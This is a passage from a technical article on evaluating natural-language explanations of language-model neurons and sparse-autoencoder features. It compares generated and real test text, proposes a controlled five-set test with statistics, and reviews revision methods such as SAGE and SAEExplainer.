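of snippets. A tester who wants to show that a group of features covers a concept should check how often the same group fires on snippets rated 0. Even with several features together, the researchers could not account for all the clear instances of each concept.

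### Comparing Clarity with Responsiveness

In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues score the same explanations on both generated and real text. Clarity, the rank comparison described earlier, uses generated sentences as the matching set. Responsiveness uses only corpus sentences, which a language model rates 0 if they don't express the concept, 1 if they partially express it and 2 if they clearly express it. Responsiveness excludes the sentences rated 1 and compares activations on the 2s and the 0s in the same way as Clarity.

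The table shows average scores for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Source of explanations | SAE width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16K | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65K | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Neuronpedia | 16K | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Neuronpedia | 65K | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Puri and colleagues attribute the low Clarity to imprecise explanations. One feature in their study activates on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". A generator given that explanation may write about leather belts, and the feature won't activate. A model that rates real sentences will still rate "two wins under his belt" as a match for "belt", so Responsiveness stays high.

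*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in general terms. An explanation that is too broad lowers Clarity, because the generator writes about things that don't activate the feature. One that is too narrow lowers Responsiveness, because the rater rejects sentences that do activate it.

An explanation that is too broad would produce low Clarity and high Responsiveness, but so would a correct explanation if the generated sentences were so unlike real text that the feature did not activate on them.

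Other results in *FADE* show that the explanations cause at least part of the problem. For the 16K SAE, replacing Neuronpedia's explanations with the researchers' own raised Clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 with the same generator. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt for the model that writes the explanations raised Clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. These results don't show why Clarity rose no higher than 0.61.

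A new explanation can also change the form of the test text. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate features of GPT-2, working from an explanation alone. One feature fires on weekdays within full sentences. When the explanation amounted to "days of the week", many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The explanation "days of the week indicating specific events" led them to write longer phrases, and the activations were larger. Both explanations name the right concept, and part of the improvement may have come from the length of the phrases.

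The gap is much smaller for neurons, which averaged 0.67 on Clarity and 0.74 on Responsiveness in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. This comparison doesn't rule out off-distribution text either, although one might expect bad generated sentences to lower Clarity for neurons too. SAE features may depend more on exact wording, and a neuron that responds to the style of generated text can get a high Clarity score for the wrong reason.

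### Why the gap does not settle the cause

Clarity and Responsiveness would differ even if the generator wrote natural text, because Puri and colleagues choose the real sentences partly by activation. For each feature, they take 50 of the sentences with the strongest activations and another 450 in equal numbers from four bands of the activation ranking: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top twentieth.

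Suppose that 5,400 of the 5.4 million sentences in the corpus mention belts, and that the feature fires only on the 540 of them that contain "under someone's belt". The feature then fires on 10% of the real sentences that mention belts. A generator that reproduced these 5,400 sentences exactly would give a Clarity of about 0.10.

For Responsiveness, the 50 strongest sentences all contain the phrase, and the rater accepts them as clear mentions of "belt". The expected number of silent belt sentences among the other 450 is

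450 × 4,860 / 5,400,000 ≈ 0.4.

The rated sample thus has about 50 belt sentences that activate the feature and usually none that don't, so Responsiveness is near 1. The gap of about 0.9 is due entirely to the broad explanation and the way the sentences were chosen.

An explanation can score high and still miss cases in real text, as one published example shows. The explanation of a feature in the 16K SAE is about frequent use of the token "self" in object-oriented programming. The feature has a Responsiveness of 0.93, but the corpus text that Puri and colleagues display includes occurrences of "self" on which it does not fire. Because that text is real, those misses count against the explanation. The researchers also conclude that the explanation lacks some crucial part of the concept.

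Dropping the partial matches adds to the difference between the scores. In one large set of ratings by GPT-4o, 24,766 sentences expressed the concept partially and 19,716 clearly, so this rule removes more than half of the sentences that expressed the concept at all. Generated sentences don't go through this step, so one that expresses the concept only partially still counts in full.

The real sentences are also taken out of their documents, but this does not control for length, because the 50 strongest are those that activate the feature without any context. A feature that usually needs a preceding paragraph could score well on them and badly on the generated sentences.

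For a fairer comparison, the tester would sample real sentences regardless of activation, have one model rate both the real and the generated sentences, and keep only those rated 2. They could then compare the firing rates directly. If the generator reproduced the corpus's mix of belts, both rates for the belt feature would be about 10%, and the explanation would clearly be at fault.

### Rare concepts and rating mistakes

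Random sampling is expensive when the concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far several scores can be from their true values. They worked on image models, but their limit for recall, or sensitivity, assumes only that the examples are independent draws. With *n* examples of the concept, the error is at most

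√( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

with probability 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, *n* has to be 185. If one snippet in 1,000 contains the concept, the tester needs about 185,000 snippets, slightly more than Anthropic rated. If one in 100,000 does, the tester needs 18.5 million. The formula is cautious, and an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs about half as many, but that is still a lot of text. At one in 100,000, a set of 160,000 snippets would contain one or two examples, which is how a search on that scale can fail for something like the Golden Gate Bridge.

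Tian and colleagues chose generated text partly because it scales better than filtering. To rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, a model has to read about 20 million tokens for each concept, while their test needs ten short texts per feature. Searching for keywords first leaves the model less to read. But a search for "Golden Gate" will miss a passage that only says "the bridge", so the result applies only to explicit mentions.

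Rare concepts also make small rating errors serious. Let π be the share of passages that contain the concept, *t* the share of those that the rater keeps, and *f* the share of irrelevant passages that it keeps by mistake. The share of kept passages that really contain the concept is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

If the concept appears in one passage in 1,000, and the rater keeps 90% of the relevant passages and one in 1,000 of the irrelevant ones, the formula gives 0.47. A perfect feature, one that fires on every relevant passage and no others, would then seem to miss more than half of the kept passages. Someone should therefore read the kept passages, or at least those on which the feature does not fire, before concluding that the feature is at fault. This takes little work compared with rating the corpus.

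Anthropic's initial check of its raters was not a very good test for this kind of mistake. The researchers compared the ratings of several Claude models, which mostly agreed, and spot-checked them by hand. But they used snippets on which the relevant feature fired, where the concept is usually present, so the check would rarely reveal mistakes on the far larger number of irrelevant snippets. The researchers also spot-checked snippets on which the features did not fire, and report that people found the concept highly relevant in those too.

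Cheaper raters make more mistakes. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, which they used for most of their scores, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2. The two models agreed on only 45% of partial matches, which is a reason to leave partial matches out of both sets.

### What a corpus leaves out

Real text can also be off-distribution if it comes from a different corpus than the one the explanation was based on. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten from each that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described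 historical events. Those from a sample of novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

All of these sentences were written by people, and each set alone would suggest a clear explanation. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They found patterns in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences but in only 14% of random sets, so the annotators weren't just seeing patterns everywhere.

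This is partly because each corpus covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's internal state. The sentences that activate the neuron most strongly on Quora and on Wikipedia therefore come from separate groups, and what the sentences in one group have in common may not be what the neuron responds to in general.

The effect may differ in size for SAE features. The study used one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer, and random directions produced the illusion as often as neurons did. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so a corpus without its trigger may contain no activating examples rather than misleading ones.

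A mixed corpus reduces the risk of this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses text from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, to study neurons that help predict a particular next token. The strongest examples for these neurons came from at least two of the collections, and the paper argues that this makes consistent behaviour more meaningful. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came only from, say, natural-language text.

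Yan and colleagues measure how stable an explanation is by resampling the test data many times and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of one. This shows how much the explanation depends on which examples were drawn, but resampling can't supply text that the corpus doesn't contain.

For a generated-text test, the first real passages should come from an unused part of the corpus used to produce the explanation. If the neuron doesn't activate on them, the explanation fails even on the corpus it was based on. If the neuron activates on them but not on passages from a second corpus, the explanation may apply only to the first corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora for this reason.

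Preparing a corpus can also remove the text that activates a feature. Puri and colleagues lost the line breaks when they split the Pile into sentences. The explaining model then had no relevant text for features that respond to line breaks, so it based its explanations on unrelated sentences. It labelled one such feature "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values", and no test on the same sentences could have found the right explanation.

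A feature that never fires on a corpus is often called dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs had no activating text on Neuronpedia. As described earlier, they tried to activate such features using words that each feature makes the model more or less likely to produce, which required no activating examples. This worked for 62% of the features they tried from SAEs trained on the model's main internal state, but only 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of the feed-forward layers.

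So a feature that doesn't fire on a corpus may still be able to fire on other text. It is less clear how often the corpus lacked ordinary text that would have activated the feature, since most of the successful inputs were two-token strings. About 4% of the tested features fired on generated sentences, which is better evidence that the corpus had missed a response.

Short inputs can also help produce explanations when a corpus has no suitable text. Liu and colleagues compared two sets of explanations for 100 Gemma features. One set started from corpus examples, and the other started from single tokens, each placed after a start-of-text token. An agent then revised both sets. Explanations were scored on whether the feature fired on matching prompts but not on closely related ones. The corpus-based explanations scored 91.4% and the others 88.5%. But a language model wrote the prompts, so these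 scores do not show how well either set would do on real text.

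## A controlled test that separates a wrong explanation from unnatural text

Comparing generated sentences with real passages that fit the same explanation shows roughly how many failures the generated text could account for, but not what is wrong with the text. The problem could be the wording, the lack of context or the generator's choice of cases. To separate these, a tester can run the neuron on several sets of texts, changing one thing at a time.

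### Fixing the claim and the threshold

The tester should write down what the explanation covers and what counts as firing before looking at any activations. For the explanation "late deliveries", that includes deciding whether a late train counts.

With a single threshold, an activation just below it counts as no activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses two thresholds. New text counted as activating a feature if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original examples. A paraphrase counted as failing to activate the feature only if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Some texts will fall between the two thresholds, and the tester should report how many.

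### Holding out real examples

The tester sets aside some of the activating examples before anyone writes the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping test data separate from the data used to write the explanation, because an explanation may fit only the examples it came from. The split should be by document, so that passages from the same web page don't end up on both sides.

The held-out examples show whether the neuron still fires under the test's own settings. They can also show that an explanation is too narrow, which firing rates on matching text can't. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and the explanation "dog" passes a test on dogs but leaves out the cat. A tester should therefore ask a rater what share of the held-out examples fit the explanation.

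### The five main sets of texts

The core of the test is five sets of equal size:

- held-out activating examples, in their real context
- the generator's paraphrases of those examples, in the same contexts
- real passages that fit the explanation, in their own contexts, which the tester picks by dataset filtering without looking at activations
- sentences that the generator writes from the explanation, each of which replaces one of those real passages in its context
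- the same generated sentences on their own

The first two sets differ in wording, the third and fourth in who wrote the passage, and the last two in context. The first and third are real text, but the tester chose the first by activation and the third by meaning. In every set, only the tokens of the passage or sentence itself count toward the score.

The generated sentences need the same contexts as the real passages because context strongly affects features. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured features of 27 SAEs at a stretch of text that stayed the same. Four of the variations changed the surrounding context or the format, and two made small local edits to punctuation or words. The context and format changes had a larger average effect than the local edits in all 27 SAEs, and the published averages imply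 that it was about three times as large. If the generated sentences and the real passages had different contexts, the effect of context could hide the effect of wording or be mistaken for it.

### Paraphrases

A paraphrase changes the wording of a text but keeps its topic, its context and the particular case it describes. For their test of TopK SAEs, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "keep the same meaning but use different words and sentence structure" and to keep the length similar. They reviewed the results by hand for meaning and kept 295 paraphrases of 150 source texts.

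They also checked how often features active on one text fired on a paraphrase of a different text. In one comparison, rare features that were active on a text stayed active on 69% of its own paraphrases, but they were also active on 45% of the paraphrases of other texts. About two-thirds of the 69% would therefore have occurred with unrelated text. The 45% rate may be so high because the researchers averaged each text's internal states into a single vector before applying the SAE. A tester who scores individual tokens should see a lower rate, but still has to measure it.

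Paraphrasing can also remove what a feature responds to. One of their source texts begins "Story highlights Tyka Nelson says", and the paraphrase begins "Tyka Nelson reveals". The paraphrase keeps the meaning but drops what looks like a heading from a news page. A feature that responds to such headings should not activate on the paraphrase, and this would not be evidence against model-written text. The problem may be common for features that respond to letter patterns, capital letters, punctuation or short strings, because almost any paraphrase will change those. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that fail to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE often have explanations of this kind.

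Paraphrasing can also silence features that barely fire on the original, and not only in TopK SAEs. Huang and colleagues also tested an SAE for Gemma-2-9B in which each feature has its own threshold. Paraphrasing silenced 62% of the cases closest to the threshold, 1.5% of those farthest above it, and about 24% overall. Two sets of originals with different activation strengths can therefore lose different numbers of cases even if the paraphrases are equally good.

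The original passages all activate the feature, so rewording them can only lower the activation rate. The tester can also paraphrase real passages that fit the explanation, whether or not they activate the feature, to see if rewording switches it on as often as off. If the feature fires on 31 of 50 passages before paraphrasing and 30 of 50 after, with about as many gains as losses, the paraphrases have only moved borderline cases across the threshold.

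### Small edits

Small edits keep nearly all of the original text's style. The tester might change "parcel" to "package", remove a comma or replace one weekday with another. If a single edit stops the feature from activating, the tester has a good idea of what triggers it. A full paraphrase rarely reveals the trigger because it changes so much at once.

If the feature keeps firing, the result is much less informative. Mei and Ma found that small edits change features less than other variations do, so the test is easy to pass. Passing it doesn't show that the feature would fire on a newly written sentence about the same thing. Fifty edits of one passage also provide little evidence about other passages, even if the feature fires on all fifty.

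### Matching generated and real text

The generated sentences may still differ from the real passages in length, position of the target, register (how formal or technical the writing is) and average surprise. A tester could generate many sentences and keep those that match the real passages on these measures. None of the generated-text tests described so far appears to select texts by register or surprise, and doing so has a serious drawback.

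Suppose the generated sentences average 3 bits of surprise per token and the real ones 5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both sets. If the tester keeps only texts between 3.8 and 4.2 bits, about 9% of each set will remain (assuming normal distributions). The tester will then be comparing unusually surprising generated sentences with unusually predictable real ones, so the result may not apply to ordinary text of either kind.

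Matching can also remove the effect the tester wants to study. "Thursday" is more predictable after "on" than at the start of a sentence. If a neuron responds to "on Thursday", selecting sentences by how predictable "Thursday" is would partly select them by whether they contain the trigger.

It is safer to control these properties when writing the sentences. The tester can fix the length and position, and ask for a customer review when the real passage is one. The tester should report the remaining difference in surprise rather than use it to select sentences.

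### A second generator or human writers

If the neuron fires on 60% of one model's sentences and 90% of another's, the first model's habits are probably lowering its score. Both models should get the same instructions and contexts.

In a related comparison in 2023, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules that responded to known topics. Their method found the right explanation 88% of the time when GPT-3 wrote the test sentences and 85% when a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model wrote them, a difference within the margin of error. The modules measured how close a text was in meaning to a key phrase, so style may have affected them less than it would affect a real neuron.

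Agreement between two generators is weak evidence that neither is at fault, because instruction-tuned models share many biases. Puri and colleagues warn that a model may describe a feature that responds to a concept only in English as if it responded to the concept in any language. Two generators with this bias would both write in English and activate the feature, so the test would not reveal that the explanation omits the English-only condition. A base model that continues a real passage makes a more distinct second generator than another chatbot does.

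Human writers differ even more from the generator, but they have habits too. The AI experts who wrote phrases for Boggust and colleagues often wrote just "Monday" for a weekday feature, which barely activated the feature. Human writers therefore need the same instructions about length and context as the generator, and they must write without a language model's help.

### Text written for a different explanation

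To detect a neuron that responds to generated prose in general, the tester also measures its response to sentences that the same generator wrote for an unrelated explanation, such as "volcanoes". The test supports the original explanation only if the neuron fires more often on the sentences written for that explanation than on the unrelated ones.

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this control in a brain study, *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. They wrote explanations for 17 voxels, small cubes of brain tissue in a scan, in each of three people. A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation. The baseline for each voxel was its average response to the other paragraphs, which the same model wrote for the same kind of story. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraphs.

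Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related explanations, such as directions and locations. A related explanation is therefore a bad choice for checking the effect of style, because the neuron may fire on the content of its sentences. It is better used in a separate test of how specific the original explanation is. When three brain areas that respond to places reacted to each other's paragraphs, Antonello and colleagues wrote narrower explanations to tell them apart, and succeeded for two of the three.

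The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL neurons shows that a score can mislead without this control. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise an explanation's concept from the activations of 16 neurons. The F1 score was 0.73 with the neurons whose own explanations were most similar to that explanation, only slightly higher than the 0.69 with 16 randomly chosen neurons.

### Blinding the checks

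Without seeing any activations, the raters judge whether each text in every set fits the written claim and whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning of its original. If they reject a paraphrase, the tester also drops its original, so that the two sets still cover the same cases.

The generator should not keep writing until it gets a particular result. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Gemini 3 Pro paraphrased passages of reasoning that strongly activated a feature. It stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if it had at least three paraphrases that didn't activate the feature and three texts without reasoning that did. This is a reasonable way to look for counterexamples, and all 248 features in that part of the study had some. But it can't measure how often a feature fires. If a feature fires on 90% of paraphrases, 50 attempts would still have about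 an 89% chance of producing at least three that don't activate it.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A feature has the explanation "late deliveries", and the tester runs 50 texts in each of the five sets.

| Set of texts | Fired | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out real examples, in context | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Paraphrases of them, in the same contexts | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
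| Real passages that fit the explanation, in context | 31 of 50 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| Generated sentences, in those same contexts | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| The same generated sentences, alone | 14 of 50 | 28% | 17% to 42% |

The held-out examples all activated the feature when the tester collected them. Two no longer activate it, perhaps because the test includes only part of each document. The feature fires on only 1 of 50 sentences written for other explanations, so it doesn't respond to generated prose in general.

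A tester who had run only the last set would have seen 14 successes in 50 and probably rejected the explanation. With all five sets, the 68-point fall from 96% to 28% splits into three parts:

- 34 points between the held-out examples and the real passages that fit the explanation
- 2 points between those real passages and the generated sentences in the same contexts
- 32 points between the generated sentences in context and alone

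The model's wording seems to have little effect, since the rate drops by only 6 points for paraphrases and 2 for generated sentences. Missing context lowers the rate much more. The remaining 34 points can't be due to unnatural text, because the feature fails to activate about as often on real passages that fit the explanation as on generated ones. Either the explanation is too broad or the feature activates inconsistently.

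The tester reads the real passages to decide between those two. Suppose 31 of them are customer complaints and 19 are neutral reports, such as shipping notices, and the feature fires on 28 of the complaints and 3 of the reports. The explanation should then probably be "complaints about late deliveries". The tester found this pattern by looking at the results, so the new explanation needs a test on new passages. If instead the passages where the feature doesn't fire look just like the ones where it does, the feature is more likely to be patchy, and the tester should check whether another feature fires in its place.

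### Calculating the intervals

The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula. If the feature fires on a share *p* of *n* texts, the limits are

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly near 0% and 100%. For 48 out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 101%.

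To compare two sets, the tester needs an interval for the difference between them. Let the first rate be *p*₁ with lower limit *l*₁, and the second *p*₂ with upper limit *u*₂. The lower limit of the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √( (*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)² ).

For the generated sentences in context and alone, the lower limit is 0.32 − √(0.138² + 0.137²), or about 0.13. The upper limit is 0.32 plus a square root of the same form, calculated from the distances on the other side.

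| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples minus their paraphrases | 6 | −5 to 18 |
| Held-out examples minus real passages that fit the explanation | 34 | 19 to 48 |
| Those real passages minus generated sentences in context | 2 | −17 to 20 |
| Generated sentences in context minus alone | 32 | 13 to 48 |

The two large differences are clearly above zero, even with 98.75% intervals, which adjust for the four comparisons. The two small differences could be zero, but the model's wording could also be lowering results by as much as 18 or 20 points. With 50 texts per set, the conclusion that the model's wording has little effect is therefore only a best guess.

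Comparing the sets text by text can narrow some of these intervals. If 18 of the generated sentences activate the feature only in context and 2 activate it only when alone, the interval for the 32-point difference shrinks to about 17 to 47 points.

All these calculations treat the texts within a set as independent, but paraphrases of the same original are not. Mei and Ma handle this by drawing whole base prompts at random, with replacement, and keeping all the variants of each one together. A tester can resample original passages in the same way, recalculate the difference thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The interval will be unreliable if the 50 texts in a set are ten paraphrases of each of five passages, because there are only five passages to resample.

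### How many texts are enough

With 50 independent texts per set, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to about 32%, or from 96% to about 77%. Detecting smaller drops takes many more texts.

| Drop from 60% to | Texts needed per set |
|---|---|
| 32% | about 50 |
| 40% | about 100 |
| 50% | about 390 |
| 55% | about 1,530 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many texts. The tester should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would change the verdict on the explanation. If a 10-point loss from model wording wouldn't matter, the tester has no reason to write 1,530 sentences to detect a 5-point loss.

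Failing to detect an effect does not show that it is small. To narrow the interval for the 2-point difference to about 10 points on either side, the tester would need about 185 texts in each set. Fifty texts per set are enough for a first test to show where the large losses are. The tester can then add texts only to the two sets whose comparison is still unclear.

### If the paraphrases fail

Now suppose the feature fires on only 10 of the 50 paraphrases and the other results stay the same. The drop from 96% to 20% has an interval of 60 to 85 points, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

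Model-written text in general isn't a plausible explanation either, because the feature still fires on 30 of the 50 sentences the same model wrote from scratch. The feature more likely responds to exact wording, perhaps the phrase "still hasn't arrived". The generator may often use that phrase when it writes about late deliveries, but switch to "has yet to be delivered" when it has to find different words.

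A quick check is to put the original phrase back into the 40 paraphrases that didn't activate the feature, leaving the rest of the model's wording alone. If the feature now activates, those paraphrases failed because they lacked the phrase. The tester can also insert the phrase into unrelated text. If "still hasn't arrived" activates the feature in a sentence about a late guest, "late deliveries" is the wrong explanation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ran a similar test with the words that most strongly activated supposed reasoning features. Inserting a few of these words into text without reasoning raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features at least slightly, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

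The generator may still phrase things oddly when it paraphrases, in ways it doesn't when writing freely. In the Tyka Nelson example, GPT-4o turned "favorite color" into "most cherished color", which few people would write. Both paraphrase tests described here used a language model, so neither can separate the effect of losing a trigger from the effect of odd phrasing. To separate them, the tester needs people to paraphrase the same 50 passages under the same instruction.

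If the feature also fires on about 10 of the human paraphrases, it depends on the original wording, regardless of who changes it. If it fires on about 45, the model's way of paraphrasing is the problem. A result of 25 would suggest that both matter, since the difference from the model's 10 would be 30 percentage points, with an interval of 11 to 46. The tester should also count how many of the original words each group kept. If people change fewer words than the model, they will preserve more triggers, and their paraphrases will seem better for that reason alone.

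### From results to likely causes

More than one cause can be present, as in the invented example. The table applies when the intervals support the differences and blind raters have accepted the texts.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real examples often fail | The test's settings differ from those used to collect the examples, or the passages are too short | Restore the original settings and the full context |
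| Real passages that fit the explanation and generated sentences in context fail equally often | The explanation is too broad, or the feature is patchy | Compare the silent passages with the others, and look for another feature that fires in its place |
| Generated sentences fire in context but not alone | Missing context, or a target too close to the start | Vary the amount and content of the earlier text |
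| Real passages fire and generated sentences in the same contexts don't, but model paraphrases do | The generator picks unusual cases of the concept or leaves out a usual phrase | Compare the cases and phrases in the two sets |
| Real passages fire, but neither generated sentences nor model paraphrases do | The model's wording, or the loss of an exact phrase | Use human paraphrases, and put the original phrases back |
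| Model and human paraphrases both fail | The trigger is in the exact wording | Insert the suspected phrase into unrelated text |
| Model paraphrases fail and human ones fire | The model's way of paraphrasing | Check how many original words each group kept, and try a second model |
| One generator's sentences fire and another's don't | The habits of one generator | Add human writers |
| Sentences written for unrelated explanations fire just as often | The neuron responds to generated prose, or to the passages placed before the sentences | Run the unrelated sentences alone, and put unrelated real sentences in the same contexts |
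| All five sets fire, but many held-out examples don't fit the explanation | The explanation is too narrow, or the neuron responds to several things | Write an explanation that covers the remaining examples and test it on new ones |

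## Explanations written or revised to pass generated-text tests

A tester can use the sets of texts described above to test any finished explanation. Some recent methods also use activations on generated text to choose or reword the explanation. If the generated text is unlike real text, the explanation itself may be wrong, and another test with similar text won't reveal the mistake.

Using generated text to revise explanations goes back to 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 write counterexamples. The generated text influenced the wording of the explanations, but the scores still came from corpus excerpts, so an explanation that merely suited GPT-4's sentences would have scored little better. Newer methods often use generated text both to revise explanations and to score them.

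### The revision loop in SAGE

In SAGE, the agent built by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 fills every role. For each feature, the procedure is:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten corpus passages that most strongly activate the feature and proposes four explanations.
2. It writes a test text for each explanation.
3. The subject model processes the text, and GPT-5 reads the feature's activations.
4. GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and writes a different text to find out why the first one failed.
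5. Once GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or has run out of turns, it reviews the evidence, requests more tests if needed, and combines the accepted explanations into one description.

Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4B as activating on English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on test texts with "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the explanation to "can't". If the "can't" texts that activated the feature were in the same style, unnatural wording probably doesn't explain the difference.

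Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. The table shows their results averaged over the layers. The first score is the share of generated sentences that pass SAGE's half-maximum threshold. The second is the 2023 correlation score, computed on held-out corpus examples.

| Subject model | Generated text, Neuronpedia | Generated text, SAGE | Corpus text, Neuronpedia | Corpus text, SAGE |
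|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's explanations also did better on corpus text in 11 of the 12 layers and tied in the remaining one, so the loop did not improve one score while lowering the other. The gains on generated text and corpus text can't be compared directly, because one is measured as a share of sentences and the other as a correlation, though the gain on generated text looks much larger. The held-out examples came from groups with high, medium and low activation, so they may include few relevant passages that do not activate the feature.

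The test that Liu and colleagues used for their own explanations also includes closely related prompts. On this test, SAGE scored 78.3% and their revision loop scored 91.4%. The loop's first explanations, before any revision, scored 82.1%, apparently on the same 100 features. Revising an explanation for one generated-text score therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another, though differences between the explaining models could also have contributed to SAGE's lower score.

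Liu and colleagues used the same score to guide the revisions and to grade the result, which weakens the 91.4% figure. Their agent also stores successful revisions as reusable "skills", which raised the share of new features that passed all their criteria from 58% to 92%. Some skills may be better ways to investigate a feature, and others may be ways to word an explanation to suit the test. Testing the skills on new features can't distinguish the two if the scoring stays the same.

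### Training the explaining model on activations

*SAEExplainer* trains a model to write explanations that pass. The model receives a feature's direction as input and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. The researchers then take several thousand other features and do the following for each:

1. The model writes six candidate explanations.
2. A generator writes four short texts for each candidate.
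3. Each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred explanation, and usually one that scored at least 15% lower becomes the rejected one.
5. Training makes the preferred explanation more likely and the rejected one less likely, a method called direct preference optimization.

The improved model then writes new candidates for a second round, mostly for the same features. Real text influences training only through the Neuronpedia explanations. The activations used to pick the winning candidate all come from generated text.

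The researchers kept several parts of training and evaluation separate:

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 15,000 to 60,000 per layer | 300 others per layer |
| Texts | four per candidate explanation | ten new ones per explanation for the main score |
| Instructions | express the concept in a concrete situation without defining it | match the description clearly in natural, grammatical English |
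| Length | 15 to 30 words | 15 to 30 words |
| Generator | "a Generator LLM" | GPT-5.4 mini |

This split prevents the model from memorising explanations of the tested features. The model could still learn which wording leads a generator to write strongly activating sentences, because both stages use short, self-contained, model-written texts.

For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% of the evaluation sentences passed the threshold with the trained model's explanations, compared with 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 54.5% for GPT-5's, and 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations. The trained model had the highest score in all six combinations of model and layer, by 2.7 to 9.3 points over the next best.

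In another of the paper's tests, three people used the explanations to pick the activating text from a pair. They averaged 43.7 correct out of 50 with the trained model's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's. The trained model's lead over Neuronpedia is large, but 50 features are too few to establish that it beats Claude. The paper describes the activating texts as "true" examples, which suggests that they came from a corpus. If they did, this test is the paper's best evidence that the gains extend beyond generated text.

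### Two opposite errors

An agent can drop a correct explanation because its own test sentences were unnatural. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of real passages that fit the explanation but only 30% of the agent's sentences, and the agent gives up after three failures in a row. If the sentences are independent, it will drop the explanation

0.7³ ≈ 34%

of the time, compared with 0.1% if its sentences worked as well as real text. Sentences in the same style tend to fail together, so the true risk is probably higher.

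SAGE reduces this risk because it can keep an explanation and try another text, but the same model writes the new text. When a review calls for more tests, the prompt also specifies simple sentences of 3 to 10 words, such as "Batteries last for hours." A feature that needs a paragraph of context could fail to activate no matter how many of these sentences are tested.

*SAEExplainer* assumes that if an explanation consistently fails to activate the feature, it must be too broad, incomplete or made up. But the failure can also come from unnatural text, so a correct explanation can become the rejected one in a training pair. Scoring only the text that activates the feature most, out of four, makes this less likely. If odd wording keeps half the texts from activating the feature, all four will fail only about 6% of the time. Like the comparison of means, though, this rule can score poor explanations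 too highly, because one activating text can be enough.

The opposite error is to choose wording that makes the generator write activating sentences but describes the neuron's real activations less well. In the weekday example, an agent might change "days of the week" to "appointments on a weekday". The generator would then write "on Thursday" in nearly every sentence, and the neuron would fire. The new explanation would pass the test easily but leave out most of the neuron's real examples, including "on Google".

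The *SAEExplainer* paper follows one feature through training:

- After imitating Neuronpedia, the model described it as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the test sentences passed.
- After the first round of activation training, the explanation was about shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ship classes, and 80% passed.
- After the second, it was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations, and 100% passed.

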